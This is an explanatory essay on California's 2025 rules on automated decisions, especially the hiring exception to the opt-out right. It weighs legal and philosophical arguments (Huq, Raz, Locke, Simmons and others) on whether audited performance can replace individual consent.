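# When audited assurance substitutes for individual consent to AI decisions

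## Opt-outs, audits and the California rule that trades one for the other

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person wholly or largely by itself, such as whether to hire an applicant, lend to a borrower or pay a benefit. Some laws give people an opt-out right, which lets them refuse such a decision beforehand and have the organisation judge them another way. Some of these laws also let the organisation withhold the opt-out if its system works. California adopted such a rule in 2025, and it affects job applicants, among others.

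Someone applies for a job at a company in California. One program reads the résumé, and another scores the applicant's tone of voice, facial expressions and gestures. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) uses this pair of tools as an example in its final regulations. The company rejects the applicant before anyone there opens the file. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person about whom the system decides. The company is the *deployer*, because it uses the system to decide, and the firm that built the software is the *developer*, or the vendor if it sells the product on. Can the applicant tell the company in advance to judge the application some other way?

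For most decisions the regulations cover, the company must either honor a person's request to opt out or offer an appeal to a human. For hiring decisions, it doesn't have to do either as long as the software "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. The company doesn't have to test whether the software meets these conditions.

A state agency created by a November 2020 ballot measure wrote the rules. It writes and enforces regulations under California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and its tasks included writing rules on opting out of automated decisions. The statute's "consumers" include job applicants and employees. The rules apply to businesses but not to government bodies or many non-profits.

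### The draft of November 2024

The California rule was more demanding when it was first proposed. Section 7221 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have let people opt out of automated technology that a business used for a "significant decision", which included decisions about hiring, pay, lending, housing, insurance, education and health care. People could also have opted out of extensive profiling (automated evaluation of traits such as a person's performance or reliability, based on systematic observation) and of the use of their data to train certain systems.

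Under the exceptions, a business could withhold the opt-out when it used the technology to decide whom to hire or admit, to allocate work and pay, or to profile people at work or in education. To qualify, it had to show that the technology was necessary for that purpose and used for nothing else. It also had to have evaluated the technology, checking both that it "works as intended" for the use the business had in mind and that it was free of discrimination against legally protected groups. It needed policies, procedures and training to ensure both.

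Instead of running its own evaluation, a business that had obtained the technology from another firm could review that firm's evaluation and any limits the firm had placed on the product's use. So an employer could refuse an applicant's request based on a test that the seller had run on its own product.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), which accompanied the draft, justifies the opt-out on the grounds that these uses of technology pose a significant risk to privacy and that people should have meaningful control over their personal information. The agency added exceptions because commenters had said an opt-out might not be feasible in some settings, and it gave same-day hiring as an example. A firm that has to fill a warehouse shift by the afternoon can't easily run a second, manual process for everyone who declines the software. The agency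 refused any exception for behavioural advertising or for training, reasoning that this difficulty does not arise there.

That is a decent reason for a narrow exception, but this one covered every hiring decision, including a four-month search, where a manual alternative may cost money but is hardly infeasible. The agency presented the evaluation as protection against misuse where offering applicants a choice was difficult. It did not argue that a good test result is as good as the applicant's own choice.

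Separately from the opt-out rules, section 7201 of the draft would have required an evaluation of any tool that identifies or profiles people by their bodies, faces or voices, when a business used it for a significant decision or for extensive profiling. The California Privacy Protection Agency pointed to doubts among regulators and researchers about whether emotion and voice recognition work and are fair. The section would clearly have covered the applicant's interview software.

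### What the agency took out

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency's proposal turned a "limited privacy framework" into "broad AI regulation" and invented opt-out rights that the statute did not contain. Mondaq (2025), a legal news service, reported that state lawmakers and Governor Newsom also strongly opposed the proposal. In May 2025 the agency published a much lighter version.

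The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, the state office that reviews regulations approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. Businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

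The largest cut narrowed the definition of the technology. The draft covered systems that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a recruiter uses as a primary factor. The final text covers only systems that replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it, meaning the business acts on the output without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

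This matters more to most applicants than any of the exceptions. If a recruiter meets those three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't cover the system, so the applicant has no right to opt out. Littler, an employment law firm, advises employers to weigh the burden of meaningful human involvement against the cost of complying. Some will presumably add a human reviewer, which might help applicants if the reviewer really reads the file. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer has analysed a score or only glanced at it.

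The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify matters for businesses and align more closely with the law of other jurisdictions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The agency estimated that 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses it counted, would have to follow the automated-decision rules. It estimated the direct cost of those rules at about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 a firm.

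The hiring exception lost most of its conditions at the same time:

- The technology no longer has to be necessary for assessing applicants, though the employer must still use it solely to assess their ability to do the job.
- The duty to evaluate the system went, and so did the duty to have policies, procedures and training.
- The clause on vendors' evaluations went too, since there was no longer an evaluation for it to replace.

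The only remaining condition is that the system works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The exception for allocating work and pay changed in the same way. The profiling exception was dropped because the rules no longer treated profiling as a separate category. Section 7201 was removed in full.

The California Privacy Protection Agency said it removed the necessity test to help businesses by "making it easier for them to qualify for this exception". It defended the new condition as a flexible standard that suits many industries and has fewer steps.

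The California Privacy Protection Agency's summary of comments on the revised text includes a complaint from the business side that the rules still covered ordinary hiring platforms and decades-old software, and that voters had never meant to regulate these. Other comments asked for more disclosure, and the agency accepted at least one of them, so a business that offers an opt-out must now explain in its notice how it will make decisions about people who opt out.

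### A condition that nobody has to check

The final wording has some merit. The draft required a business to evaluate its system, which can be done badly, so an employer with a poor system and a flattering evaluation might have kept its exception. The final text requires the system to work, and an employer whose system doesn't work loses the exception whatever its test reports show. Regulators often prefer standards of this sort because they leave the method to the people who know the business.

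But a standard about results needs someone to measure the results, and the final text does not define "works". A program that ranks applicants slightly better than chance works in some sense, and an employer that mainly wants to get through 10,000 applications quickly may be content with it. The employer also does not have to hold any particular evidence when it refuses an opt-out.

The employer does have to carry out a risk assessment, weighing the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of using their data. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, the employer does this itself and may consult outsiders. The report must describe the system's logic (including any assumptions or limitations), its output and the planned safeguards. Measures to ensure that the system works are among the safeguards a business may, but need not, consider. The agency also cut a draft requirement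 that the employer identify its evaluations in the assessment.

If the agency or the state's attorney general demands the report, the business must provide it within 30 days. Otherwise the business submits only summary information, chiefly the number of assessments and the types of data involved, with an executive's sworn statement that the assessments took place. For systems that were running before the regulations took effect, the first assessment is not due until 31 December 2027, so an employer with an older system could refuse opt-outs throughout 2027 on the ground that its software works, without having produced any written assessment of it.

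The applicant can't do much to fill the gap. Before the software runs, the employer must give a notice that names the exception it relies on and explains in plain language how the system reaches a decision. Afterwards the applicant can ask about the system's logic and how the employer used the output. The employer can withhold trade secrets, and these provisions don't require it to hand over test results. The agency also dropped a draft requirement to notify people when a significant decision goes against them.

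The second half of the condition gives the applicant even less. The draft required that the system "does not discriminate", while the final text requires only that it does not "unlawfully discriminate". The agency described this change as harmonising the rules with existing law, which is fair enough. But the applicant then gives up the opt-out in return for an assertion that the software works and a promise to obey laws the employer already had to obey.

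Neither version required an independent audit, although another part of the same regulations requires a yearly cybersecurity audit when a business's handling of personal data poses a significant security risk. The statute calls for a process that keeps those audits thorough and independent. The auditor may be an employee, but the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the business did not try to influence the auditor's findings. The agency applied this model of independent checking to the security of the applicant's data but not to the software that judges the applicant.

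### Consent, refusal and appeal

It is tempting to describe the California rule as one that swaps consent for testing. Strictly speaking, what it swaps is weaker than consent.

*Consent* is a person's agreement to something that others may not otherwise do. Elsewhere in its regulations, the California Privacy Protection Agency requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Silence does not count, so someone who closes a pop-up window without clicking "accept" has not consented. An *opt-out right* lets the company go ahead unless the person objects, so an applicant who never reads the notice is assessed by the software without having agreed to anything. Even at its strongest, the California rule lets businesses make automated decisions about people who have not consented to them.

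Where people have a right to opt out, the agency has taken some care to make it usable. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, may not require the person to open an account, and may not retaliate. If someone opts out after the software has started, the business has 15 business days to stop. It must then wait a year before asking the person to reconsider. Apart from the ban on retaliation, the section sets no standard for the quality of the alternative process, and it does not require that a human make the decision.

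In a *human appeal*, a person reconsiders a decision after it has been made. Under the final rules, a business can avoid offering an opt-out for any significant decision by offering an appeal. The reviewer must consider what the decision subject submits, know how to interpret the system's output and have the authority to overturn the result. These requirements are close to the definition's criteria for human involvement. An employer can therefore avoid the rules entirely by involving a competent person in making every decision, or avoid only the opt-out requirement by having one review the decisions that people contest.

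The appeal exception and the hiring exception are separate, and an employer needs only one of them. A company that uses software to reject an applicant can therefore rely on the hiring exception and offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Companies must offer one or the other when they use software to decide on dismissals, promotions, loans or housing, because no exception for systems that work applies to those decisions. The agency's example of same-day placements explains only a little of this difference.

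### Audit, certification and validation

*Assurance* is any evidence someone offers to show that a system meets a standard, from a company's own spreadsheet to an outside laboratory's certificate. The applicant's case shows why the words for its different forms have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably.

An *audit* is an examination of a system against stated criteria. It is a first-party audit if the deployer conducts it and a third-party audit if an independent body does. The vendor's evaluation in the California draft was neither, because the employer did not conduct it and the vendor, which did, had a product to sell. *Certification* is a formal statement by a body that a system, or the process that produced it, meets a standard. Such statements may certify very little. For example, the sworn statement that California executives must file about risk assessments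 confirms only that the assessments happened, not that any hiring system is accurate.

*Validation* is narrower, and it is the most important for the applicant. It means testing whether a system's outputs predict or measure what the deployer wants them to, for people like those the system will assess. To validate the interview software, an employer might compare the scores of people it hired with how well they later did the job, and check whether the comparison holds for older applicants or people with a foreign accent. A program can run without error and still fail this test, because it may precisely measure facial movements that are unrelated to how well someone will do the job.

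The draft's phrase "works as intended" could have meant either kind of success. For tools that read faces and voices, the California Privacy Protection Agency expected a business to consider the populations, locations and contexts in which it would use the tools, which is close to validation. The final version's phrase, "works for the business's purpose", comes with no such guidance.

### Three questions in one clause

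The hiring exception is a few lines long because it treats three questions as one: whether the system works, who says it works, and whether proof that it works entitles the deployer to use it on someone who would rather they didn't.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An untested program may work very well without anyone being able to show that it does. An independent body may certify a program that turns out to be useless, and whether auditors reliably catch such failures is an empirical question. The third question stays open even when the first two have good answers. Suppose a university laboratory with no stake in the interview software has validated it on thousands of similar applicants. The applicant might accept every number in the study and still object to not having been asked.

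That objection is about *legitimacy*, the moral entitlement to hold decision-making power over other people. This is different from using power well, since a usurper may govern competently. It is also different from public acceptance, since people put up with many things that nobody had a right to impose. Whether legitimacy requires individual consent seems to vary from case to case. A surgeon with a superb record still may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. But an examiner marks a student's paper without asking whether the student agrees to this examiner, and few people think the student has a complaint if the marking is sound. Much of the disagreement about automated decisions is over whether a hiring algorithm is more like the surgeon or the examiner.

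There are three main positions. The first is that testing is enough, because people are owed accurate and fair decisions, and a deployer that can show it makes such decisions may make them without asking for consent. The second is that people must keep the power to refuse, because no evidence about a system's performance can replace a person's own say over who or what judges them. The third is that appeal and democratic approval should replace both testing and the individual right to refuse, because a public decision about which systems are acceptable, with a human to correct mistakes, protects people better than either alternative.

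California's Section 7221 starts with a right to refuse an automated decision. A business can choose to offer a human appeal instead, and in hiring it can rely on the claim that its system works.

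## The case that a tested system may decide without asking

People who think testing is enough treat a hiring program like an examiner, who can mark a student's paper without the student's permission. They don't have to believe that current systems are good, only that a system with good evidence behind it needs nobody's permission. Several independent arguments support this conclusion, so someone who rejects one may still accept another.

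### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

Most governments, however, favor a right to a human decision, at least officially. According to *The right to human decision*, the European Union, China, the United States and the African Union have all endorsed some version of it. Some versions let people contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, and others let them opt out in advance.

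*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest argument against such a right. Huq writes about governments that use predictions to hand out benefits or coerce people, as in welfare and bail. He leaves out private companies, partly because they use algorithms in too many different ways. Applying his argument to a Californian employer therefore extends it, although he lists hiring among the decisions that machines can plausibly make.

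Huq points out that people shape every machine decision by choosing the data, labeling it and picking the outcome to predict. A right to a human decision would therefore add something only if a human stepped in after the machine had classified someone, and he doubts that this would help. For tasks that both can do, he thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes. One study he cites estimated that relying on a machine's forecasts in domestic violence arraignments could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. In other studies, predictions were less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk tool.

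The hard case for him is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, usually involves some kind of hearing, which would surely have helped Taylor.

Huq replies that the law should give the applicant a good system rather than a correct result. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will convict some innocent people. Huq's test is how many errors the whole process makes, and human review can add to them. Reviewers may overturn right answers as well as wrong ones, and people with money and education are more likely to ask for a review, whether or not the machine got their case wrong. Wrongly approving an application also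 does harm, because the money could have gone to someone who needed it. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, an applicant often has nothing relevant to add.

Another complaint is that predictions drawn from other people's records fail to treat anyone as an individual. Huq answers that governments already coerce people on this kind of evidence when they require seatbelts or childhood vaccines. He makes an exception for blame. If a court punishes a man because people like him often commit a crime, the punishment doesn't depend on what he did, so it gives him no reason to behave. That exception won't help a job applicant or a borrower, since employers and lenders are making predictions rather than assigning blame.

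Huq treats discrimination as a serious problem that human decisions don't solve. He thinks a system's errors deserve careful scrutiny when they fall mainly on one race or sex. But the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, and human judges face the same difficulty while making more errors overall. An agency can also correct a biased program in one place, which it can't do with thousands of officials.

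Huq is pessimistic about individual privacy rights in general. People price the same information differently depending on whether someone offers to buy it or asks them to pay to protect it. They also accept small rewards now in exchange for losses that may be permanent. The underlying problem is that a few organisations hold most of the data, and Huq doubts that individuals can correct this by each exercising their own rights.

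Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to have the predicted outcome. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He concedes that lawyers still have to work out the details of the last requirement.

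Huq explains this right most clearly in a later essay in the magazine Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Taylor could demand to know whether the system's design produces a high error rate and whether vulnerable groups suffer most of the errors. She could also make the designer justify its choices against the best technology available, but she could not insist that a judge reopen her own file. Huq would rather have compulsory audits or an ombudsman enforce the right than leave it to individual lawsuits, and his companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, combines advance regulation with litigation on behalf of many people at once. In court, Taylor would therefore be one member of a group challenging the system. If the group won, the system would improve, but she might still not get housing.

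In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's view and ties it to testing, validation and repeated audits. He adds that people often like automation. For example, customers who use eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. But these customers chose to use eBay, so their behavior is poor evidence for taking away people's choice about automation.

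One of Huq's own examples is a bigger problem for his argument. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels, roughly 34,000, were false. Human officials working with the system over the same period had a false fraud rate of about 44%. Huq responds in Psyche that this is not much better than flipping a coin. That is true, but 44% is about half the machine's rate, and a claimant facing a large fine would prefer the human officials. The comparison is rough, because the two may have handled different kinds of claims. Still, it shows that the general finding about human review, which comes mostly from tools that predict reasonably well, is little help to someone facing a bad tool. Huq's case against the human decision-maker holds only after someone has established that the machine is good.

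His standard for "good" also differs between the two pieces. The article requires common industry performance, while the essay requires a justification in light of the best available technology. The difference is large for interview software, because if every vendor sells a product that barely predicts job performance, they all meet the article's standard.

Even on the weaker standard, Huq's argument gives little support to a Californian employer that relies on the hiring exception. He says an organisation should abandon machine evaluation of employees if it has no good measure of job performance to predict. He also wants outsiders to examine the system, which California doesn't require.

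### Raz on authority as a service

Huq explains why a person has no complaint about losing a worse judge, but says less about what gives the better judge a right to decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential answer, the service conception of authority, and defended it again in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this view, an authority earns its right to direct people by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

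Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- The person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- On the matter in question, it is more important for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself. This is the independence condition.
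- The authority arrives at its directives by weighing the reasons that already apply to her. This is the dependence thesis.

Raz holds that reasons are facts, not wishes. A patient has a reason to take a drug that will cure her even if she doesn't believe in it. Consent has only a marginal role in his account, where it can make an authority legitimate if it would otherwise fall just short.

Suppose a hospital uses software to set insulin doses. Patients who follow it keep their blood sugar in the safe range on 80% of days, compared with 60% when they choose their own doses. The software aims at the patients' health, and few of them care about choosing the number of units themselves, so all three conditions seem to hold. Now suppose the same hospital has equally good software for deciding who should undergo a risky operation. Many people would want to make that choice themselves even if they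 chose slightly worse, and the independence condition protects their right to do so whatever the test results, because the tests measure only the quality of the choice and not the value of making it oneself.

The normal justification thesis also applies person by person. A diabetic doctor who manages 90% on her own has no reason to defer to software that would get her to 80%. A good average result therefore doesn't show that everyone has reason to defer. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) builds a framework around the people whom a good rule fits badly.

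A lender fits the theory less well than a hospital. A borrower has a reason to avoid debts she can't repay, and a lender that predicts defaults better than she can may save her from one. But lenders mostly weigh their own profits. A card company might make the most money from customers who struggle, pay late fees for years and eventually clear the debt. Using a model that predicts profit very well, it might approve exactly the people who ought to stay away. The company would then violate the dependence thesis, however many tests its model passed.

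A lender could reply that it needs no authority, since it isn't commanding anyone and may refuse to lend its own money. That is a fair point about the loan, but it doesn't settle whether the lender may choose how to judge a person over her objection. The lender can't use Raz's argument to defend that choice, because it has just said that it doesn't exercise authority. An employer's position is weaker still, because it picks staff for its own benefit and the program serves the applicant only when it spares her a job that wouldn't suit her. Raz's account therefore supports hospitals more than lenders and lenders more than employers, yet hiring is where California lets a business offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

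There is also a dispute about whether people must know that an authority meets the conditions. Kirby finds passages in Raz's work that support each side. In 2006 Raz wrote that the legitimacy of an authority must be "knowable to its subjects", meaning that they could establish it through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. If he is right, a system can't gain authority over anyone from a test whose results the company keeps to itself. The purpose of an audit would be to let the people affected by the system find out whether they should defer to it. Someone who examined the evidence and had good reason to remain unconvinced would keep something close to a right to refuse.

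Without that condition, a system that works has authority even if nobody can tell that it works. California's final rule is similar. Kirby argues that Raz must choose between keeping the condition, which lets him say that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgement, and dropping it, which lets him defend a government that promotes good lives among citizens who have mistaken ideas about what is good. Keeping the condition is more attractive for anyone who wants assurance to replace consent, because without it the assurance is unnecessary.

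Some critics reject the basis of this approach. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis fails to identify when democratic authority is legitimate. Defenders of refusal deny that competence entitles anyone to decide for others.

### How much consent is worth

Much of the writing on medical ethics and privacy gives reasons to doubt that asking people for consent protects them. A right to refuse looks less valuable to people who share that doubt.

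In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a waiver. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and a patient's consent sets that duty aside for one operation. Consent therefore depends on other duties and can't replace them. It also can't be complete, because a patient who agrees to a procedure under one description has not agreed to every consequence of it, and a longer form only adds more descriptions. In an earlier article, *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), O'Neill argued that the real value of consent procedures is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

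If consent only serves to assure people that they aren't being deceived, an independent laboratory's audit might give an applicant better assurance than a notice she doesn't read. But O'Neill, one of the best-known critics of consent forms, still concludes that patients should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw consent they have already given.

Privacy law raises a problem of scale. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, use the legal scholar Daniel Solove's phrase "privacy self-management" for the American approach, which gives people notices and choices and leaves them to protect their own privacy. Solove argued in 2013 that people can't do this because too many organisations hold their data, few people read the notices, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed trivial separately. Someone who applies for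 100 jobs and spends ten minutes on each employer's notice about automated decisions would spend almost 17 hours reading notices.

Reading carefully may not help either. Pistilli and Trevelin recall how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. Shoppers don't expect buying cotton balls to reveal a pregnancy, and an applicant who learns that software will analyse her tone of voice is no better able to guess what it will infer. Pistilli and Trevelin's other main worry is that people can't remove their data from a model once a company has trained it. This matters less here, because an applicant who declines a video interview before it starts has no data to remove.

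All of this weakens the idea that clicking "accept" gives a company permission. But if people rarely give valid consent, it doesn't follow that companies may proceed without it. One might equally conclude that companies have less permission than they think. Refusing also takes less knowledge than agreeing. A person can sensibly decline a test because she doesn't understand it, but it would be odd to agree to it for that reason. Solove himself, writing with Matsumi (Solove and Matsumi 2024), objects that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted and leave out the rest of a person's life, although they concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

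Defenders of testing can instead appeal to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement that people would give under specified conditions. If human screeners would wrongly reject 200 of 1,000 qualified applicants and software would wrongly reject 120, applicants who don't know how either method will treat them each have a good reason to choose the software. But none of them has chosen it, and some of the 120 would have got through under the human screeners. Hypothetical consent is a reason to think the software is a sensible policy for the group, but it doesn't bind the applicants as their actual consent would.

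In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund proposes *normative consent*, which concerns what people ought to agree to rather than what they would agree to. In his example, a flight attendant tells an able-bodied passenger after a plane crash to follow her instructions so that they can help the injured, and he refuses to accept her authority. Most people already think that agreement given at gunpoint is void. Estlund argues that a refusal can also be void if it was wrong to refuse, so the passenger is under the attendant's authority even though he refused it.

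For automated decisions, this would mean that an applicant's refusal doesn't count if she had a duty to accept the system. But the principle can't hold everywhere. A surgeon may not take a man's kidney for his dying brother, even if the man is wrong to refuse. Being scored by a machine seems to fall between this case, which concerns what others may do to a person, and Estlund's example, which concerns who may give orders.

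Even if the principle applies, someone has to show that refusing would be wrong. An applicant with a stammer who declines to let software grade her speech is hardly in the passenger's position. A good audit alone doesn't make her refusal wrong, since people may generally turn down good things. Any duty to accept has to rest on how refusals affect other people.

### What refusals cost other people

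Suppose 1,000 people each want to borrow $10,000. Of these, 800 are safer borrowers, who default 5% of the time, and 200 are riskier ones, who default 30% of the time. The lender has an accurate score that tells them apart. For simplicity, assume the lender loses the whole loan when someone defaults and covers its losses with an upfront fee on every loan. A safer borrower then pays $500 and a riskier one $3,000.

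Now the law gives everyone a right to refuse the score. Riskier borrowers have more to gain from refusing, so 150 of them opt out, along with 50 safer borrowers who dislike being profiled.

| Group | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| People who keep the score | 800 | 52.5 | 6.6% |
| People who opt out | 200 | 47.5 | 23.75% |
| People who opt out, once the safer ones return | 150 | 45 | 30% |

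The lender can't distinguish between the people who opted out, so it charges each of them $2,375. The 50 safer borrowers are now paying nearly five times what they would have paid with the score, so they opt back in. The lender then charges the remaining 150 riskier borrowers $3,000 each, the same as they would have paid with the score. Everyone still has the right to opt out, but nobody saves money by using it. Economists call this process adverse selection.

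So far the refusals have hurt only the safer borrowers who valued their privacy. They would have to pay an extra $1,875 to keep it, largely because of who else opted out. The other safer borrowers pay $500 throughout.

If the law caps the fee for people who opt out, so that the right is worth using, other borrowers bear part of the cost. Suppose the cap is $1,000, the average for the whole pool, and the same 200 people opt out. The lender collects $200,000 from them and expects to lose $475,000. If it spreads the missing $275,000 over the 800 who kept the score, each pays about $344 more, and a safer borrower's fee rises from $500 to $844. Those borrowers have some grounds for saying that other people's refusals are costing them money. Riskier borrowers who opt out gain, and some people will think that fair, but they are then defending the opt-out as redistribution rather than as personal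 choice.

Huq argues that appeals to a human reviewer attract people with false stories as well as people with true ones, and that the reviewer can't easily tell them apart.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the lender learns nothing about people who refuse the score. If a loan officer could read bank statements and sort the refusers as well as the score does, at an extra cost of $100 each, a safer borrower who opted out would pay $600 and nobody else would pay anything. In practice the officer would probably do somewhat worse than the score, and the cost would fall between the two cases. The argument is strong against a right to avoid assessment altogether, but much weaker against an ordinary opt-out, which only changes the method of assessment. The example also assumes that the score is accurate and that borrowers can refuse it, which credit law mostly doesn't allow.

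The people who avoid automated decisions are not always the riskier ones, either. *Analog Privilege* (Levesque, 2024) describes how wealthy people get humans to deal with them while everyone else gets machines. Child welfare systems flag poor families who use mental health services funded by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Families who pay a private therapist for the same treatment never enter the data. They avoid the system by paying for private care, not by exercising a legal right to refuse, so denying everybody an opt-out would not bring them in. To do that, the state would have to collect records from private therapists. Their example therefore doesn't support denying opt-outs on the theory that officials will fix a system faster if influential people are stuck in it too.

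### Lifts, bridges and aircraft

Defenders of testing can also point to ordinary life. People ride lifts without signing a consent form, drive over bridges without asking who designed them, and board aircraft without reading the maintenance log. They rely on inspection, and having to approve the lift cables themselves would make them no safer. People who live under a flight path don't even choose to take part. A falling aircraft could kill them, but planes that meet public safety standards may still fly overhead without each household's consent.

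This argument is a good reply to the view that every risk one party imposes on another requires individual consent, but it has several gaps as a defence of automated decisions.

A lift's owner and its passengers both want the lift not to fall. An employer may mainly want to save time, while each applicant wants a fair hearing, so a test that satisfies one needn't satisfy the other. Failure is also far easier to see in a lift. When a cable snaps, everyone knows, and engineers can find the cause. When hiring software rejects a good applicant, the employer never learns how well she would have done the job.

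An inspector can test a lift with sandbags because only the passengers' weight affects whether it can carry them. Interview software, however, may work well for most applicants and badly for people with a particular accent. Unlike a lift, it also judges the people who use it, and someone may trust an engineer's calculations completely and still mind having a machine rate her reliability.

Some automated systems are more like lifts than others. A program that checks whether a benefits claimant has entered a valid date of birth makes no real judgement about her, and it would be strange to demand a right to refuse it. Software that estimates how honest she is does judge her, so it is much less like a lift.

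People can also avoid many inspected machines. Someone who is afraid of lifts can often take the stairs, and a nervous flyer can sometimes take the train, without having to prove that the inspectors were wrong. But an applicant whose industry screens everyone with the same software has no such alternative.

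## The case that people must keep the power to refuse

Defenders of refusal want applicants, claimants and patients to be free to avoid an automated decision, just as someone nervous about elevators is free to take the stairs. They want this to hold even when the system has passed every test, because they think test results don't determine who is entitled to decide.

### Who may decide, how, and for what ends

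*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) builds on the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may hold power over other people, how they should use it, and what ends it should serve. In a bail decision, it matters whether the magistrate hears both sides and applies the rules consistently, and whether she aims at public safety or at punishing an enemy. It also matters that she is the magistrate. A spectator in the public gallery can't set bail, even if he predicts reoffending better than she does.

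Accuracy, fairness and efficiency are standards for how someone uses power. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that much of the writing on automated decisions treats them as if they also determined who may hold that power.

Their everyday example is a friend who is bad with money. She spends impulsively and likes risky investments, while you have an excellent record and care about her. Suppose she would earn 3% a year on her $20,000 and you would earn her 7%. After ten years, she would have about $12,500 more if you managed the money. That gives her a good reason to take your advice, but it doesn't entitle you to run her finances.

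Stone and Mittelstadt accept that other considerations can outweigh this complaint. They point out that the apartheid government of South Africa was justified in enforcing the law against murder, even though it had no right to rule. Similarly, a hospital might be right to use accurate triage software in a disaster even if nobody had properly authorised it. They also accept that someone can lose a legitimate power through bad conduct. So an audit can't show that a deployer had authority in the first place, though it can show that the deployer has exceeded it.

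The friend is an awkward model for hiring, though, because her money is already hers, whereas a job belongs to nobody until the employer offers it. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that existing law may already give employers legitimate power to screen applicants and lenders legitimate power to set loan terms. They are concerned with new power, especially when outside experts take over decisions that used to belong to someone else. Their example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool whose developer, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention.

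A vendor that counts a flat tone of voice against candidates likewise sets hiring policy for every employer that buys its product. The employer can answer that it chose the vendor, as it might choose a recruitment agency. That seems a good answer if the employer knows the criteria and can change them, but not if it can't say what they are. The friend example is much closer to medicine and public benefits, where the decision concerns a person's own body or money she is already legally entitled to.

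### Raz's likely rejoinder

Stone and Mittelstadt name Raz among their opponents, but he could reply that his theory gives the right answer about the friend. Its independence condition excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which probably include most adults' finances.

This is a good defence of Raz, but it depends on the friend wanting to manage her own money. If she finds the subject boring and doesn't care who picks her index fund, Raz's conditions seem to hold, yet it would still be wrong to log into her account and move her savings without asking.

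Raz could answer that authority is a power to give directions. The friend might have a duty to follow your directions even if you have no right to touch her account. That also seems correct, but it doesn't help most deployers. Hiring software scores the applicant, and the employer acts on the score, without the software directing her to do anything.

### Actual consent

The classic alternative is John Locke's argument in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent. He meant consent that people actually give, unlike the hypothetical consent that defenders of testing rely on.

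Few citizens ever formally agree to their government, so Locke also counted tacit consent, which a traveller could give just by using a country's roads. David Hume mocked this in 1748. He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and can't afford to leave has not agreed to be ruled, any more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A job applicant is in much the same position if she submits to interview software because every employer in her industry uses it.

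A. John Simmons, a contemporary follower of Locke, accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that most existing states, including decent ones, lack legitimacy. In his 1999 article *Justification and Legitimacy*, he separates the case for having an institution from its rights over a particular person. A gym may be clean, cheap and well run, which are all reasons for it to exist, but they don't entitle it to bill someone who never joined. Similarly, an audit can provide evidence that hiring software works well, but it doesn't establish a right to use the software on an applicant who never agreed to it.

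Simmons also explains when silence can count as consent, which bears directly on opt-outs. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he imagines a chairman who tells the board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for their agreement, they have a definite time in which to object, objecting is easy, and it won't do them serious harm.

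An opt-out that met these conditions would come close to real consent. A clear notice, a week to respond, a one-click form and an equally good alternative might be enough, but a paragraph deep in a privacy policy would not be.

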